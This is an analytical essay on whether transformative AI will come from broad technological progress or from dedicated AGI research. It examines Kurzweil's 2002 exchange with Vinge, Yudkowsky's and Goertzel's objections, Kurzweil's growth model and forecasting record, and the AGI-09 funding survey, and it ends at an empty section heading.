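# Will general technological progress or dedicated research bring transformative AI?

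## What did Kurzweil claim, and what is in dispute?

The technological singularity, or "the Singularity", is a predicted break in human history that would follow the appearance of minds more intelligent than any human. People who expect it disagree about what will cause it. Some think it will come from progress in many fields, such as faster chips, better networks and brain science, most of it made for other reasons. Others think much depends on the people who set out to build a general artificial intelligence, and on how carefully they work. An early and very brief version of this disagreement appeared in June 2002, in an online chat that the website SCIFI.COM held with the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

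In *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), a programmer using the name Singu asked how a programmer could take part in research leading to the Singularity. Kurzweil replied that the Singularity would emerge from many thousands of smaller advances, including three-dimensional molecular computing, the reverse engineering of the brain, software techniques and communication technologies. "There's no single Singularity study," he wrote. "It's the result of many intersecting revolutions."

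Vinge answered that there were several intertwined paths. One was "pure AI". Another was intelligence amplification, in which better interfaces gradually make the computer an extension of its user's mind. He also listed the Internet, with its large-scale collaboration, and improvements in people themselves, such as better natural memory, which would make the early interfaces easier to set up.

Neither man named a project. The programmer had asked what to do and got two descriptions of how the future would arrive.

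### The people

Kurzweil had spent his career on pattern recognition, developing machines to read print and to synthesize or recognize speech. At the time of the chat he was working on an automated stock market fund and writing *The Singularity Is Near*, which came out in 2005. Vinge was a novelist, mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University, and he had been using the word "singularity" in this sense since a 1982 conference on AI.

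Eliezer Yudkowsky was in the audience and asked the guests two questions. He was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organization he had co-founded in 2000 that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Within days he posted a long complaint about the chat, *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002), to a mailing list. He was replying to Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with a higher opinion of Kurzweil. Goertzel had founded an AI company called Webmind, according to the biographical note *Ben Goertzel*, and by June 2002 he was designing a system called Novamente. That month, his post *RE: Seed AI* (2002) explained to the same list how Novamente might learn patterns of thought by interacting with people. Both men had projects they could have told the programmer about.

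### Two things called the Singularity

Vinge and Kurzweil used the word "singularity" for different things. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected the change to come from technology creating entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He gave four ways this might happen: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks together with their users might "wake up", interfaces might become so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, or biology might improve the human brain. He argued that once such minds drive progress, it speeds up, and that this progress includes making still more intelligent minds at shorter intervals. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, and Vinge (2010) kept to those dates. He distinguished this change from ordinary progress, which seemed to him to be what the mathematician John von Neumann had in mind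 when he spoke of a "singularity" in the 1950s. Without superhuman minds, Vinge thought, ordinary progress would produce only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book, Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Singularity*, had described it as a merger of human and machine intelligence. In the chat, he expected "strong AI", meaning a machine able to pass for human in a written conversation (the Turing test), by 2029. "But that's not the Singularity," he wrote, and he put the Singularity in the mid-2040s. Yudkowsky asked about this gap in one of his two questions, and Kurzweil answered that such machines would need time to multiply, become true superintelligences and combine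 with nanotechnology.

Kurzweil's reply to the programmer depends heavily on his definition of the Singularity. If it is a period in which the whole of technology accelerates, it is almost true by definition that there is no single study of it. Someone in 1780 could have joined a project to build a better steam engine, but not one to bring about the Industrial Revolution. Vinge's Singularity begins with something that a team might in principle build, so it is a real question whether some project will build it first, and whether a programmer ought to join that project. Yudkowsky later wrote on his website that the kind of Singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip.

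The term "Singularity" has more than these two senses. A few months before the chat, the transhumanist philosopher Max More distinguished three in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002): a wall beyond which nobody can predict anything, runaway self-improving AI that may leave humans behind, and a fast but continuous surge out of the human condition. Kurzweil replied that his models implied at least the surge.

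The term "transformative AI" avoids most of this. It means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and it leaves open whether any machine is superhuman or any curve goes vertical. Two other terms describe what a system can do. Narrow AI is a system built for one kind of task, such as reading print or playing chess, and Kurzweil said in 2002 that there were already hundreds of examples. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system able to learn and reason across most domains at about human level or above, which is roughly what Kurzweil meant by strong AI. Nobody in the chat used the newer term. Goertzel popularized it with a book in 2007, at the suggestion of Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*. A large enough collection of narrow systems might transform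 an economy without AGI, and an AGI might transform very little if it cost too much to run.

General technological progress means advances in chips, networks, data, software and science that people make for purposes other than building general AI. Dedicated research is work whose stated aim is to build general AI or to make its arrival go well. In 2002 people called this work Singularity research.

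### Four claims

With the terms in place, it is possible to pull apart four claims that the dispute tends to run together.

1. Many fields: the ingredients of transformative AI come from many separate lines of work.
2. Sufficiency: those ingredients are enough, without anyone aiming at general AI.
3. Date: aiming at general AI hardly changes when transformative AI arrives.
4. Outcome: aiming at general AI, or at making it go well, hardly changes how things turn out.

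Kurzweil makes the many-fields claim outright in his answer to the programmer, and hardly anyone disputes it. But the claim doesn't settle whether general progress would be enough without dedicated research. The Moon landings drew on metallurgy, computing, medicine and a dozen other fields, and no amount of progress in those fields would have put a person on the Moon if nobody had been trying to go there.

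The answer also suggests, without quite stating, that general technological progress is enough. A programmer asks for a project, and Kurzweil offers a list of technologies. Yudkowsky also asked what the guests would say to the first team to build a self-improving AI if that team were in the chatroom. Kurzweil doubted that there was any such clear threshold. He said that self-improving AIs already existed within narrow constraints, and that "over time, these narrow constraints will get less narrow". If narrow systems broaden by themselves, nobody has to aim at a general one. (His law of accelerating returns, the claim that each generation of an information technology helps to build the next, is meant to explain why separate advances should add up in this way.) But his list also includes the reverse engineering of the brain, and a few months earlier he had told More that he expected this work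 to go far enough to recreate the brain's mental powers by 2029. Anyone who reverse-engineers a brain in order to recreate its powers is aiming at general AI. So the answer allows for dedicated research as one of the thousands of advances, and denies only that it is the decisive one.

The conclusion that dedicated research is largely irrelevant also requires the claims about date and outcome. Suppose that general progress would produce transformative AI by 2060 with nobody aiming at it, and that a determined effort would produce it by 2030. General progress is then sufficient, but the effort still matters enormously. The effort also matters if the date is fixed but the builders' care decides whether the machines do what people want. At an April 2002 gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, Kurzweil moderated an open discussion of the Singularity, while Yudkowsky's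 session was titled "Reaching for a Swifter and Safer Singularity" (Angelica, 2002, *Singularity is a major focus of Foresight SIGs*). The words "swifter" and "safer" contradict the claims about date and outcome, respectively.

Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil held those two claims. He wrote that Kurzweil's view left no role at all for individual action, but Kurzweil's own statements are less clear-cut.

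On the date, Kurzweil said in the chat that the technology trends he had gathered over the past century "all continued quite smoothly through wars", depressions and recessions. In the exchange with More, he called halting progress "essentially impossible". These statements are about what could hold progress back, and a process that is very hard to stop can still be easy to speed up. He also thought conditions could change the pace, since he said in the chat that a totalitarian government in control of technology slows things down. In his 2005 chapter he went further and made effort part of the model, saying that as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people devote more resources to it and its growth rate rises. His example was the computer industry, which grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in revenue by the time he wrote.

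Kurzweil could consistently make a weaker claim than the one about the date. He could say that total effort matters, but that people will supply it without any special resolve because there is money in it, so no single person or programme shifts the date by much. That may well be good advice for one programmer, but it does not imply that the date would stay the same if all dedicated research disappeared.

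Kurzweil sometimes predicted a good outcome and sometimes said the outcome was uncertain. In the chat he predicted that superintelligences would serve unenhanced humans and honor them as forebears, and he did not make this depend on anyone's work. He also expected the "more thoughtful parts of our civilization" to be the ones that reach superintelligence. His advice to Yudkowsky's imaginary team was a joke, "Respect your elders". Yet when More worried that people would treat the Singularity as a salvation that others would deliver, Kurzweil said he shared More's antipathy toward "passive singularitarianism", because technology could go badly wrong on the way. In 2005 he wrote that the outcome was still open because the Singularity would also give people more power to do harm. That view implies that people's actions affect the outcome, though he could still doubt that a research programme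 is the right response.

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky defined "singularitarian" differently. Kurzweil used it to mean a person who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it implies for his or her own life. In a remark preserved on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky said, "I define the term to involve activism."

Vinge accepted the inevitability but rejected the conclusion drawn from it. He argued in 1993 that competition makes the Singularity unavoidable if it is possible at all, since whoever forbids an advance in automation only ensures that someone else gets it first. But he also wrote in that essay that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions", and compared the situation to an avalanche set off by a small nudge, though he admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious. He took the same position in the chat. When the host asked why vastly superior minds would bother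 to serve humans, Vinge quoted an answer he had heard from Yudkowsky, "They were designed originally to like us", which requires someone to design them that way. He told the imaginary team that surefire safety advice was hard to find, but that arms races against the clock seemed most likely to end in disaster.

### A chip for games

The line between general progress and dedicated research can move while people go on doing the same work. This is a further difficulty for all four claims, except perhaps the one about many fields.

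Engineers who design processors for computer games want smoother pictures and more sales, so their work is general technological progress. But drawing a scene takes many simple calculations at once, and so does training a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers. A laboratory that wants to build a general model therefore buys the game chips. At this stage, the chipmaker's work is still general progress and the laboratory's is dedicated research. Then the laboratory's orders grow until they are worth more than the gamers' orders, and the chipmaker designs its next processor around training. The same engineers do much the same work, and they may still say that their aim is to sell chips. The new processor counts as general progress if we judge by what the engineers say, but as dedicated research if we judge by who is paying and what for.

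Vinge had noticed something similar about intelligence amplification, which he said was proceeding "in most cases not even recognized for what it is by its developers". Kurzweil's inventions are also hard to classify as either general technological progress or dedicated research. He sold reading machines and speech software as products, but he also believed that human intelligence is mostly pattern recognition.

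A careless definition of dedicated research can settle the dispute in advance. Kurzweil is wrong by definition if it includes everything that ends up inside a general model, and almost certain to be right if it includes only work that nobody else would have paid for. Classifying work by the stated aim of the people who do it is imperfect, as the chip shows, but it favors neither side. By that test, the game processor counts as general progress, and the laboratory's decision to spend its budget on ten thousand of them to train a general model counts as dedicated research.

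## Why would separate advances in many fields be enough?

When Kurzweil told the programmer in 2002 that there was no single study to join, he already had a long argument that none was needed. The argument starts with the price of computers and ends with a machine that can do what a person can. At nearly every step, the people doing the work have some other goal, such as faster payroll processing or a treatment for deafness.

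The first step is hardware. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the computing speed that $1,000, adjusted for inflation, would buy for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators like those of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Progress within each technology started slowly, sped up and then leveled off, but each time a new technology took over before overall progress could level off. The amount of computation that an inflation-adjusted dollar bought doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. Kurzweil predicted that Moore's Law would end by 2019, but he expected computing to keep improving as three-dimensional circuits replaced flat chips.

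The next field is brain scanning. Researchers could already cut a frozen brain into very thin slices and image the connections in each, though far too slowly to do a whole brain. Scanners for living brains were also getting sharper. Kurzweil expected robots the size of blood cells to scan the brain from inside its capillaries by about 2030. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his 2005 book as claiming that the resolution of scanning tools was doubling every year and that databases of scans were growing just as fast.

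Researchers then turn the scans into working models, one brain region at a time. Kurzweil's main example was software by Lloyd Watts that imitates five parallel pathways of human hearing and can locate and identify sounds in real time. A group in San Diego had connected electronic neurons to neurons from spiny lobsters, and the mixed network settled into the same kind of stable pattern as a fully living one. In March 2001 Kurzweil said detailed models of several dozen brain regions existed. He called it conservative to expect a model of every region within 30 years.

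The last step is to combine the hardware and the models. Kurzweil estimated that one brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. On his curve, $1,000 would buy about that much computing power around 2023. He predicted that computers with that power, running software based on what people had learned from the brain, would pass the Turing test by 2029.

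Hardly anyone in this chain has to care about general AI. Businesses pay for computers, hospitals pay for scanners, and deaf patients and people with Parkinson's disease need implants that do the work of damaged parts of the nervous system. In a passage from the 2005 book included in the collection *Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil credited the whole movement to "myriad small advances, each with its own particular economic justification".

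### The brain as an existence proof

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, described his analysis of the brain as something like an existence proof in mathematics, which shows that something exists without necessarily showing how to find it. If every method AI researchers now use failed, there would still be a slower route, because the brain is a physical object that produces human intelligence out of cells and chemistry. Someone could run a copy of it if they could record its parts and connections in enough detail, knew how each kind of part behaves, and had a large enough computer. The copy should then think roughly as the original did, even if nobody had a theory of thinking.

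Goertzel (2007) said it was obvious that you could make an AI by mapping what the brain does and emulating it in a machine. If the brain turned out to rely on strange quantum effects, he added, you would just need a quantum computer. But he thought this approach would take until around 2040, because neuroscientists did not understand higher-level thought at all. He guessed that with a concerted funding effort, computer scientists could quite possibly build a powerful AGI by 2020 without waiting for neuroscientists. He admitted that this was riskier, since the designers might not be smart enough.

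The proof therefore shows what is possible, but not when it will happen. Dedicated research is also still necessary, because no hospital needs a complete running copy of a healthy brain, and whoever builds one will be trying to build a general intelligence. But general progress can make that last project smaller. If scans and computers get cheap enough, a job that would have needed a national program in one decade will need only a university department in the next, and it will no longer matter much which department goes first. This is probably the most defensible version of Kurzweil's position.

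### The growth model

Kurzweil needed a reason to expect the price of computing to go on falling. The law of accelerating returns is that reason, and he gave it a small mathematical model. Let *V* be the computing power that a unit of money buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power, because engineers use today's computers to design the next ones:

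$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so

$$W = W_0\, e^{c_1 c_2 t}$$

and *V* grows along with it.

This gives a constant doubling time, while Kurzweil's data showed a shrinking one. He therefore added *N*, the total spending on computation, and assumed that it grows exponentially too. Knowledge now grows in proportion to all the computation people are paying for, which is *N* times *V*:

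$$N = c_3\, e^{c_4 t}, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 N V = c_1 c_2 c_3\, e^{c_4 t}\, W$$

The solution has an exponential inside an exponential, with *A* a constant:

$$W = A \exp\!\left(\frac{c_1 c_2 c_3}{c_4}\, e^{c_4 t}\right)$$

That is doubly exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

The 2001 essay has the right assumptions but the wrong answer. Its final formula is V = Cₐ(C_b^(C_c t))^(C_d t), which Kurzweil called a double exponential. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this is really a constant raised to a multiple of t², and the growth rate rises only in a straight line. He gave the correct form four years later, in the appendix to his book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). The slip does no harm to his dates, which agree with a separate curve that he fitted to the twentieth-century data:

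$$S = 10^{\,6.00\,(20.40/6.00)^{(\text{year}-1900)/100}\;-\;11.00}$$

Here *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. This curve is a true double exponential, and in 2023 it reaches 10¹⁶, his 2005 figure for one brain.

Kurzweil's date depends far more on the doubling time than on the estimate of the brain's power, which critics often attack. He allowed in the appendix that simulating the important nonlinear behavior in every neuron might need about 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times the estimate of 10¹⁶. On his curve, this increase delays the date by less than nine years, to about 2031. If price-performance had doubled only every two years from 2000 onward, $1,000 would not buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second until about 2044, or 10¹⁹ until the 2060s.

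In this model, the growth of knowledge depends on human effort, which is a problem for anyone who wants to say that effort is irrelevant. Dividing dW/dt by *W* gives a growth rate of c₁c₂N, in which only spending, *N*, changes. If people stopped spending, knowledge would stop growing, and if they doubled their spending, its growth rate would double. This is easy to miss because Kurzweil wrote *N* as a function of time, so the model doesn't include anyone's decision to spend more or less.

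Kurzweil expected cheaper computing to attract more spending, and called this another feedback loop in his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004). But then spending should depend on price-performance (*V*) rather than on time. If spending rises in proportion to *V*, then dW/dt is proportional to W², and knowledge (*W*) becomes infinite at a definite date. Kurzweil considered equations of this kind in the appendix and set them aside because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. Writing spending as a function of time avoids the infinity, but omits the feedback that was supposed to explain the spending.

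The model also fits the numbers poorly. If the growth rate is proportional to spending, then spending should have roughly tripled as the doubling time fell from three years to one. The growth of the computer industry since the 1940s shows that spending rose by far more. So the model gets the general shape of the curve right but greatly exaggerates how much more spending speeds up progress, though Kurzweil did present it as a first-order analysis.

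He also derived the double exponential without relying on spending, from a network effect in which each piece of knowledge becomes more useful as the number of other pieces grows. This adds a term proportional to W × log W. He justified the term by arguing that the trends to date appear to have that form, so the term describes the acceleration but doesn't provide independent evidence of its cause.

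### Who keeps the curve smooth?

Kurzweil thought it remarkable that such smooth curves came out of chaotic events. He wrote that each point represents "an intense human drama of innovation and competition". He also mentioned, but did not accept, a more mundane explanation from Randy Isaac, IBM's head of basic science, that Moore's Law was "a set of industry expectations and goals".

If Isaac was right, chip performance has improved steadily because companies use the trend to set their targets. A chipmaker that expects its rivals to double their performance in two years sets its own engineers the same target, and hires more of them if they fall behind. So the smooth trend doesn't show that progress happens without deliberate effort.

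The early part of the curve is Kurzweil's best evidence against this. Nobody had plotted the trend in 1910, so nobody could have been trying to follow it, and industry targets can't be the whole explanation. But people still chose to build and pay for every one of those machines, for example to count the population for the census or to read coded messages in wartime. The early points therefore don't show that the curve would have risen if people had wanted less computing.

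The human genome project, one of Kurzweil's own examples, is a problem for his argument here. When it began, critics pointed out that it would take thousands of years at the current speed, yet it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. Kurzweil rightly took this as evidence that progress can be exponential when critics expect it to be linear. But sequencing got faster while people were working very hard toward a stated goal with a deadline, so the example doesn't show how fast it would have improved without that goal.

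The argument carries over from computers to general AI only if customers will pay for each small step. By 2007, the US National Institutes of Health and the Army's intelligence command had paid Goertzel for pieces of his Novamente software, but they needed only fairly simple pattern mining and language analysis. None of his customers wanted to fund the long effort to build a system that could reflect on itself. This evidence comes from one small company with something to sell, at a time when nobody had a general system worth buying. Still, it shows that a series of profitable steps can stop well short of general AI, at least for a while.

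### Does a scan explain anything?

The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized the book in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006). Proulx (2007), summarizing Goertzel's response, lists three of McDermott's objections. The first two are that Kurzweil had not proved that an AI Singularity was upon us, and that it was unrealistic to think machines would augment their own capacities without limit. The third directly challenges the brain argument by saying that even if we succeed in scanning a brain into a computer, we still won't understand human intelligence.

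Goertzel replied in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). He found McDermott's case against self-improving AI inadequate and thought Kurzweil had done an excellent job of working out one of several plausible scenarios. His own alternative was an AI that learns in a virtual world, such as a talking parrot in the online game world Second Life that would learn language from thousands of human players.

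In Goertzel's outline of Kurzweil's route, people first scan brains, then build emulations, then study the emulations, and only then design an AGI that can improve itself. McDermott is right that the scan explains nothing, but by the time anyone needs an explanation, they have a running emulation to study. They can stop it, copy it, change one connection and restart it, which nobody can do with a living person. The emulation would already be a human-level machine, even if nobody understood it.

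The objection is a bigger problem for Kurzweil's dates. His figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second is for a functional simulation, which reproduces what each brain region does and skips most of the detail. Researchers have to understand a region to know which details they can safely skip. Without that understanding, they must copy everything, which takes something like 10¹⁹ calculations per second or more, and much better scans. Kurzweil's dates assume the lower figure, so they don't apply to the version of the argument that needs the least understanding.

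### The complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published a broader critique in *MIT Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They expected none of these to succeed by 2045.

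They argued that science moves irregularly. Nobody could have scheduled the discovery of long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a connection between neurons, even with a faster computer. They also thought that each advance in understanding reveals more that we don't understand, which they called the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their main example, that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons. They thought the same brake applied to AI research.

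Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied within days of the attack that duplication could avoid the problem, because scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this argument. A detailed scan of a brain is not enough to simulate it, just as a sharp photograph of a clock is not enough to build a working one without knowing that one part is a spring and how stiff the spring is. They said that researchers knew too little about how the parts of a brain behave, and that this knowledge was not growing exponentially either.

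In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book, because he cited only the 2001 essay and did not answer the book's arguments. One of those arguments was that understanding keeps pace with observation. Scanning tools and databases were doubling every year, and in Kurzweil's experience researchers turned new data into working models with little delay.

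Kurzweil also calculated that the human genome holds only 30 to 100 million bytes of information after compression. Because the genome contains the brain's design, he concluded that the design is about a billion times simpler than the finished brain. This is a good argument against the view that the brain is endlessly complicated, but a weaker reply to Allen and Greaves, who were asking how long it would take to work out the design. Even a short set of instructions can be very hard to understand, and understanding the genome also requires knowing what cells do with it. Kurzweil also said in 2001 that a brain's complexity increases more than ten million times as it interacts with the world, and the genome doesn't contain that added complexity.

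His third reply, which did not depend on neuroscience, was that ordinary software was improving too. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he recalled that a speech recognition package in 1985 cost $5,000, had a 1,000-word vocabulary, could not process continuous speech and took three hours to train. He compared it with what people could buy for $50 when he wrote. The software had improved, but partly because computers were faster, and companies, including his own, had spent years working specifically on speech recognition.

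The exchange between Allen and Kurzweil could not settle much, because neither had measured the right thing. AI Impacts commented that Allen's claims were purely qualitative, so one couldn't tell whether progress would be too slow to reach its goal by a particular date. It also complained that Kurzweil argued software would develop fast without comparing its speed with that of hardware. This is a serious gap because his argument is meant to predict a date.

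### A different route to the same date

Nobody has emulated a human brain. The systems that have come closest to general AI are large language models, neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text by predicting what comes next. Kurzweil overrated scanning as a source of software, while Allen and Greaves underrated the third of their routes, which starts from scratch.

He also saw other ways to get the software, though he thought reverse engineering the brain was the "most compelling". In the 2001 essay he described training large neural networks to understand language and then having them read "all of the world's literature", and he expected computers to read on their own by the 2010s. By 2006 he was writing that the brain was not the only source of intelligent algorithms and that, until very recently, it had not been a major one.

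Language models therefore don't refute the existence proof, which was always meant to hold if other methods failed. They even give some support to the claim that separate advances in many fields would be enough. According to notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006), in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, Kurzweil told a symposium of AI researchers in July 2006 that collecting images for pattern recognition had once been daunting but no longer was, because the internet held so much data. People had put that data online for their own reasons, and it later turned out to be what a learning machine needed.

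But the change from brain scanning to language models removes much of the reason to believe Kurzweil's date. With brain scanning, he could list what was missing, such as resolution, speed and memory, and watch each of them improve. Nobody in 2005 had a comparable list for language models, because nobody knew that predicting text would achieve so much. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the year, but mostly for reasons other than the ones he gave.

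He has kept both of his predicted dates. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, he has repeatedly said that an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029. He also says that by 2045 people will merge with machines, multiplying their intelligence a billionfold. He was already predicting the merger, and the 2045 date, when he expected the software to come mainly from brain scans.

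The later date depends on computing power, not brain scans. As AI Impacts reconstructs the calculation, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, about as much as all human brains combined. With a trillion dollars a year spent on computers, each year's new machines would then have a billion times the computing power of the human race. AI Impacts could not see why a billion should be the threshold, or why the upheaval should not already come in the early 2030s, when each year's new machines would match all living brains.

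### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil often points to his record as a forecaster, and several people have checked it. In the most careful check, 34 volunteers graded 105 predictions for 2019 that he had made in 1999. Twenty-four of them graded every prediction, and the group gave 3,078 grades in total. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% impossible to decide, 15% weakly false and 52% false (the total is 101% because of rounding). His predictions for 2009 had done much better.

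Kurzweil's predictions are hard to grade, as the title of IEEE Spectrum's skeptical attempt, *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, suggests. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, the earlier grading of the 2009 predictions, suggested why Kurzweil and his graders disagree so often. If he expressed himself unclearly, graders may have marked a prediction he never meant to make, and most random predictions are false. If a prediction was vague, a charitable grader could call it basically true and a strict one would not. Luu graded strictly in *Futurist predictions* and gave Kurzweil 7%. In a reply, *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, another writer said they would evaluate track records quite differently. The methods differ so much that 7% and 24% don't really measure the same thing, but neither score is a good reason to trust a predicted date to within a few years.

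The kinds of mistakes Kurzweil made are more informative than his score. Many of his failed predictions for 2019 concerned virtual reality. He had predicted phone calls with three-dimensional images so realistic that a caller could seem to be in the room, and widely available artificial touch that was fully convincing. Cheap computing helps with such products, but somebody still has to design them, make them comfortable and find people who want them. A forecaster who predicts a product's arrival from hardware trends assumes that all this work will be done on time. Kurzweil makes the same assumption in his argument for human-level AI, a much harder product.

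Goertzel complained in 2007 that Kurzweil was too confident, and wished he had given ranges with his dates. Kurzweil has instead bet that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. The bet is narrower than what he now predicts, because a machine could pass for human in a typed conversation and still be unable to do everything that any human can do.

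## Why did Goertzel and Yudkowsky want dedicated research?

Goertzel did not accept Kurzweil's date of 2029 as a limit, because a trend line only shows when something will happen if people carry on much as before. Hardly anyone had a job building general AI in 2007, and he thought paying a few teams to do it could bring the date well forward. Yudkowsky also thought dedicated research could bring AI sooner, but by 2002 he was at least as worried about what the AI would do, and he believed a good result had to be designed.

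Both men also thought that people who understood intelligence could build an AI before anyone copied a brain. Any one of these arguments about speed, outcome and method could be right even if the others are wrong. For instance, a crash program could bring a dangerous AI sooner, and careful design could make an AI safer but delay it.

### Ten years, with funding

Goertzel thought AGI could arrive within about ten years if someone funded teams to work on it directly. He contrasted two ways it might come about: narrow AI could improve steadily and slowly become general, or people working explicitly on AGI could make a breakthrough. His own proposal in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* takes the second route, with an AI that learns in virtual worlds and need not think like a human.

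Dedicated funding matters much more if AGI needs a breakthrough. A breakthrough may require a few people to work for years on a system that does nothing useful until it is nearly finished, in which case the date of AGI depends heavily on whether anyone will pay them. Funding an AGI team makes little difference if AI instead develops through a series of improvements that each pay for themselves. For example, a search engine could start to answer simple questions, then harder ones, and later book flights and write letters. After thirty years it could do most of what an office worker does, even though nobody set out to build AGI.

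Goertzel had reason to believe that customers wouldn't pay for dedicated research, since his own had paid only for the simpler pieces of Novamente. He also ran one of the teams that stood to receive funding for such research.

Nobody built AGI in those ten years, but this neither refutes nor supports Goertzel's forecast, because nobody had funded AGI teams in 2007 on the scale he wanted. A better test is what the money would have paid for. A generous funder in 2007 might well have paid for ten years of work on the wrong design. Goertzel had discounted neural networks, which came to lead the field. Novamente combined several kinds of AI, and nobody has got a system of that kind to do what large language models do.

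Goertzel could still have been right that dedicated teams speed up progress. A funder in 2007 who somehow knew to back neural networks might have brought transformative AI sooner, but could not have bought chips as good as those of 2020 at any price.

### Twenty-one researchers at a conference

In March 2009 Goertzel and two colleagues surveyed 21 people who attended AGI-09, a conference for AGI specialists in Washington (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011, *How long until human-level AI?*). They asked when AI would pass a Turing test, match a third-grade pupil, do Nobel-quality science and surpass human level. They also asked how those dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year.

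The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would pass a Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. The imaginary money moved predictions by only a few years. (A typo weakens this result a little, because the questionnaire sometimes gave the sum as $1 billion.)

Some respondents doubted that massive funding would help, even though they would have benefited from the money. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, took this as a sign that the doubts were sincere. Several respondents thought massive funding would slow the field down because many scholars would turn to administration and making money. Another expected it to corrupt the field and crush dissenting views. Several preferred modest grants to many groups over a crash program like the Manhattan Project, and pointed to well-funded efforts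 that followed a single paradigm and failed, such as Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project.

These doubts support Kurzweil less than they seem to. Many respondents thought that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated and capable researchers, and that such breakthroughs did not depend on massive funding, which is a strong claim in favor of dedicated research. Only one published comment sounds like Kurzweil. That respondent argued that AGI would have to wait for tools developed from earlier tools, and that even a crash project could not make those tools mature at once.

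Twenty-one people is a small sample, and six of them were doctoral students. As AI Impacts pointed out, people who attend an AGI conference are also probably much more optimistic about AGI than most AI researchers. In a 2006 poll of academic AI researchers, most of whom did not work on AGI, 41% said it would take more than 50 years for computers to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen.

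The AGI specialists surveyed did not foresee which method would work best. Most favored combining many approaches. Among the single techniques listed, probability theory got the most support, ahead of neural networks. Large companies have since done roughly what the respondents warned against, and the enormous sums they spent on one family of methods have produced the most general systems so far. The respondents may still have been right about 2009, when nobody knew which approach to fund.

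### Understanding instead of copying

Kurzweil's best argument was that the brain proves human-level intelligence is possible, so people could copy it if every other method failed. Yudkowsky accepted this, but thought that an understanding of intelligence might allow people to build AI earlier, without reverse-engineering the brain. The logic is simple enough to write down. If *T* is the date of the first human-level AI, then

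$$T = \min(T_{\text{copy}},\; T_{\text{understand}},\; T_{\text{other}})$$

where each term on the right is the date at which one route would succeed. Adding a route can bring the first success forward or leave it where it was, but cannot push it back, unless the routes compete for the same people and money. A date for copying the brain is therefore a latest date for AI, and only if the copying itself goes to plan.

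The formula doesn't show how much earlier another route might succeed. If nobody were going to understand intelligence until 2100, trying to understand it would not bring transformative AI any sooner. Kurzweil could at least measure the resolution of brain scanners, but Yudkowsky and Goertzel had nothing comparable to measure, which is a serious weakness in a claim about timing.

Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil left the idea out because it was hard to defend in public. Audiences more readily believe that scientists can model a brain than that they can understand intelligence. Yudkowsky joked that the combined argument was too complex for television.

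Developers reached language models by one of the other routes, without copying a brain or first working out what intelligence is. They know how the training works, but often can't explain how the trained network arrives at a particular answer. So Yudkowsky and Goertzel were right that AI could advance a long way without a brain scan, but wrong to expect that the progress would come from understanding intelligence. This lack of understanding hardly matters for when transformative AI arrives, but it matters a great deal for the outcome, because Yudkowsky was counting on that understanding to make the AI safe.

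### A man with an idea

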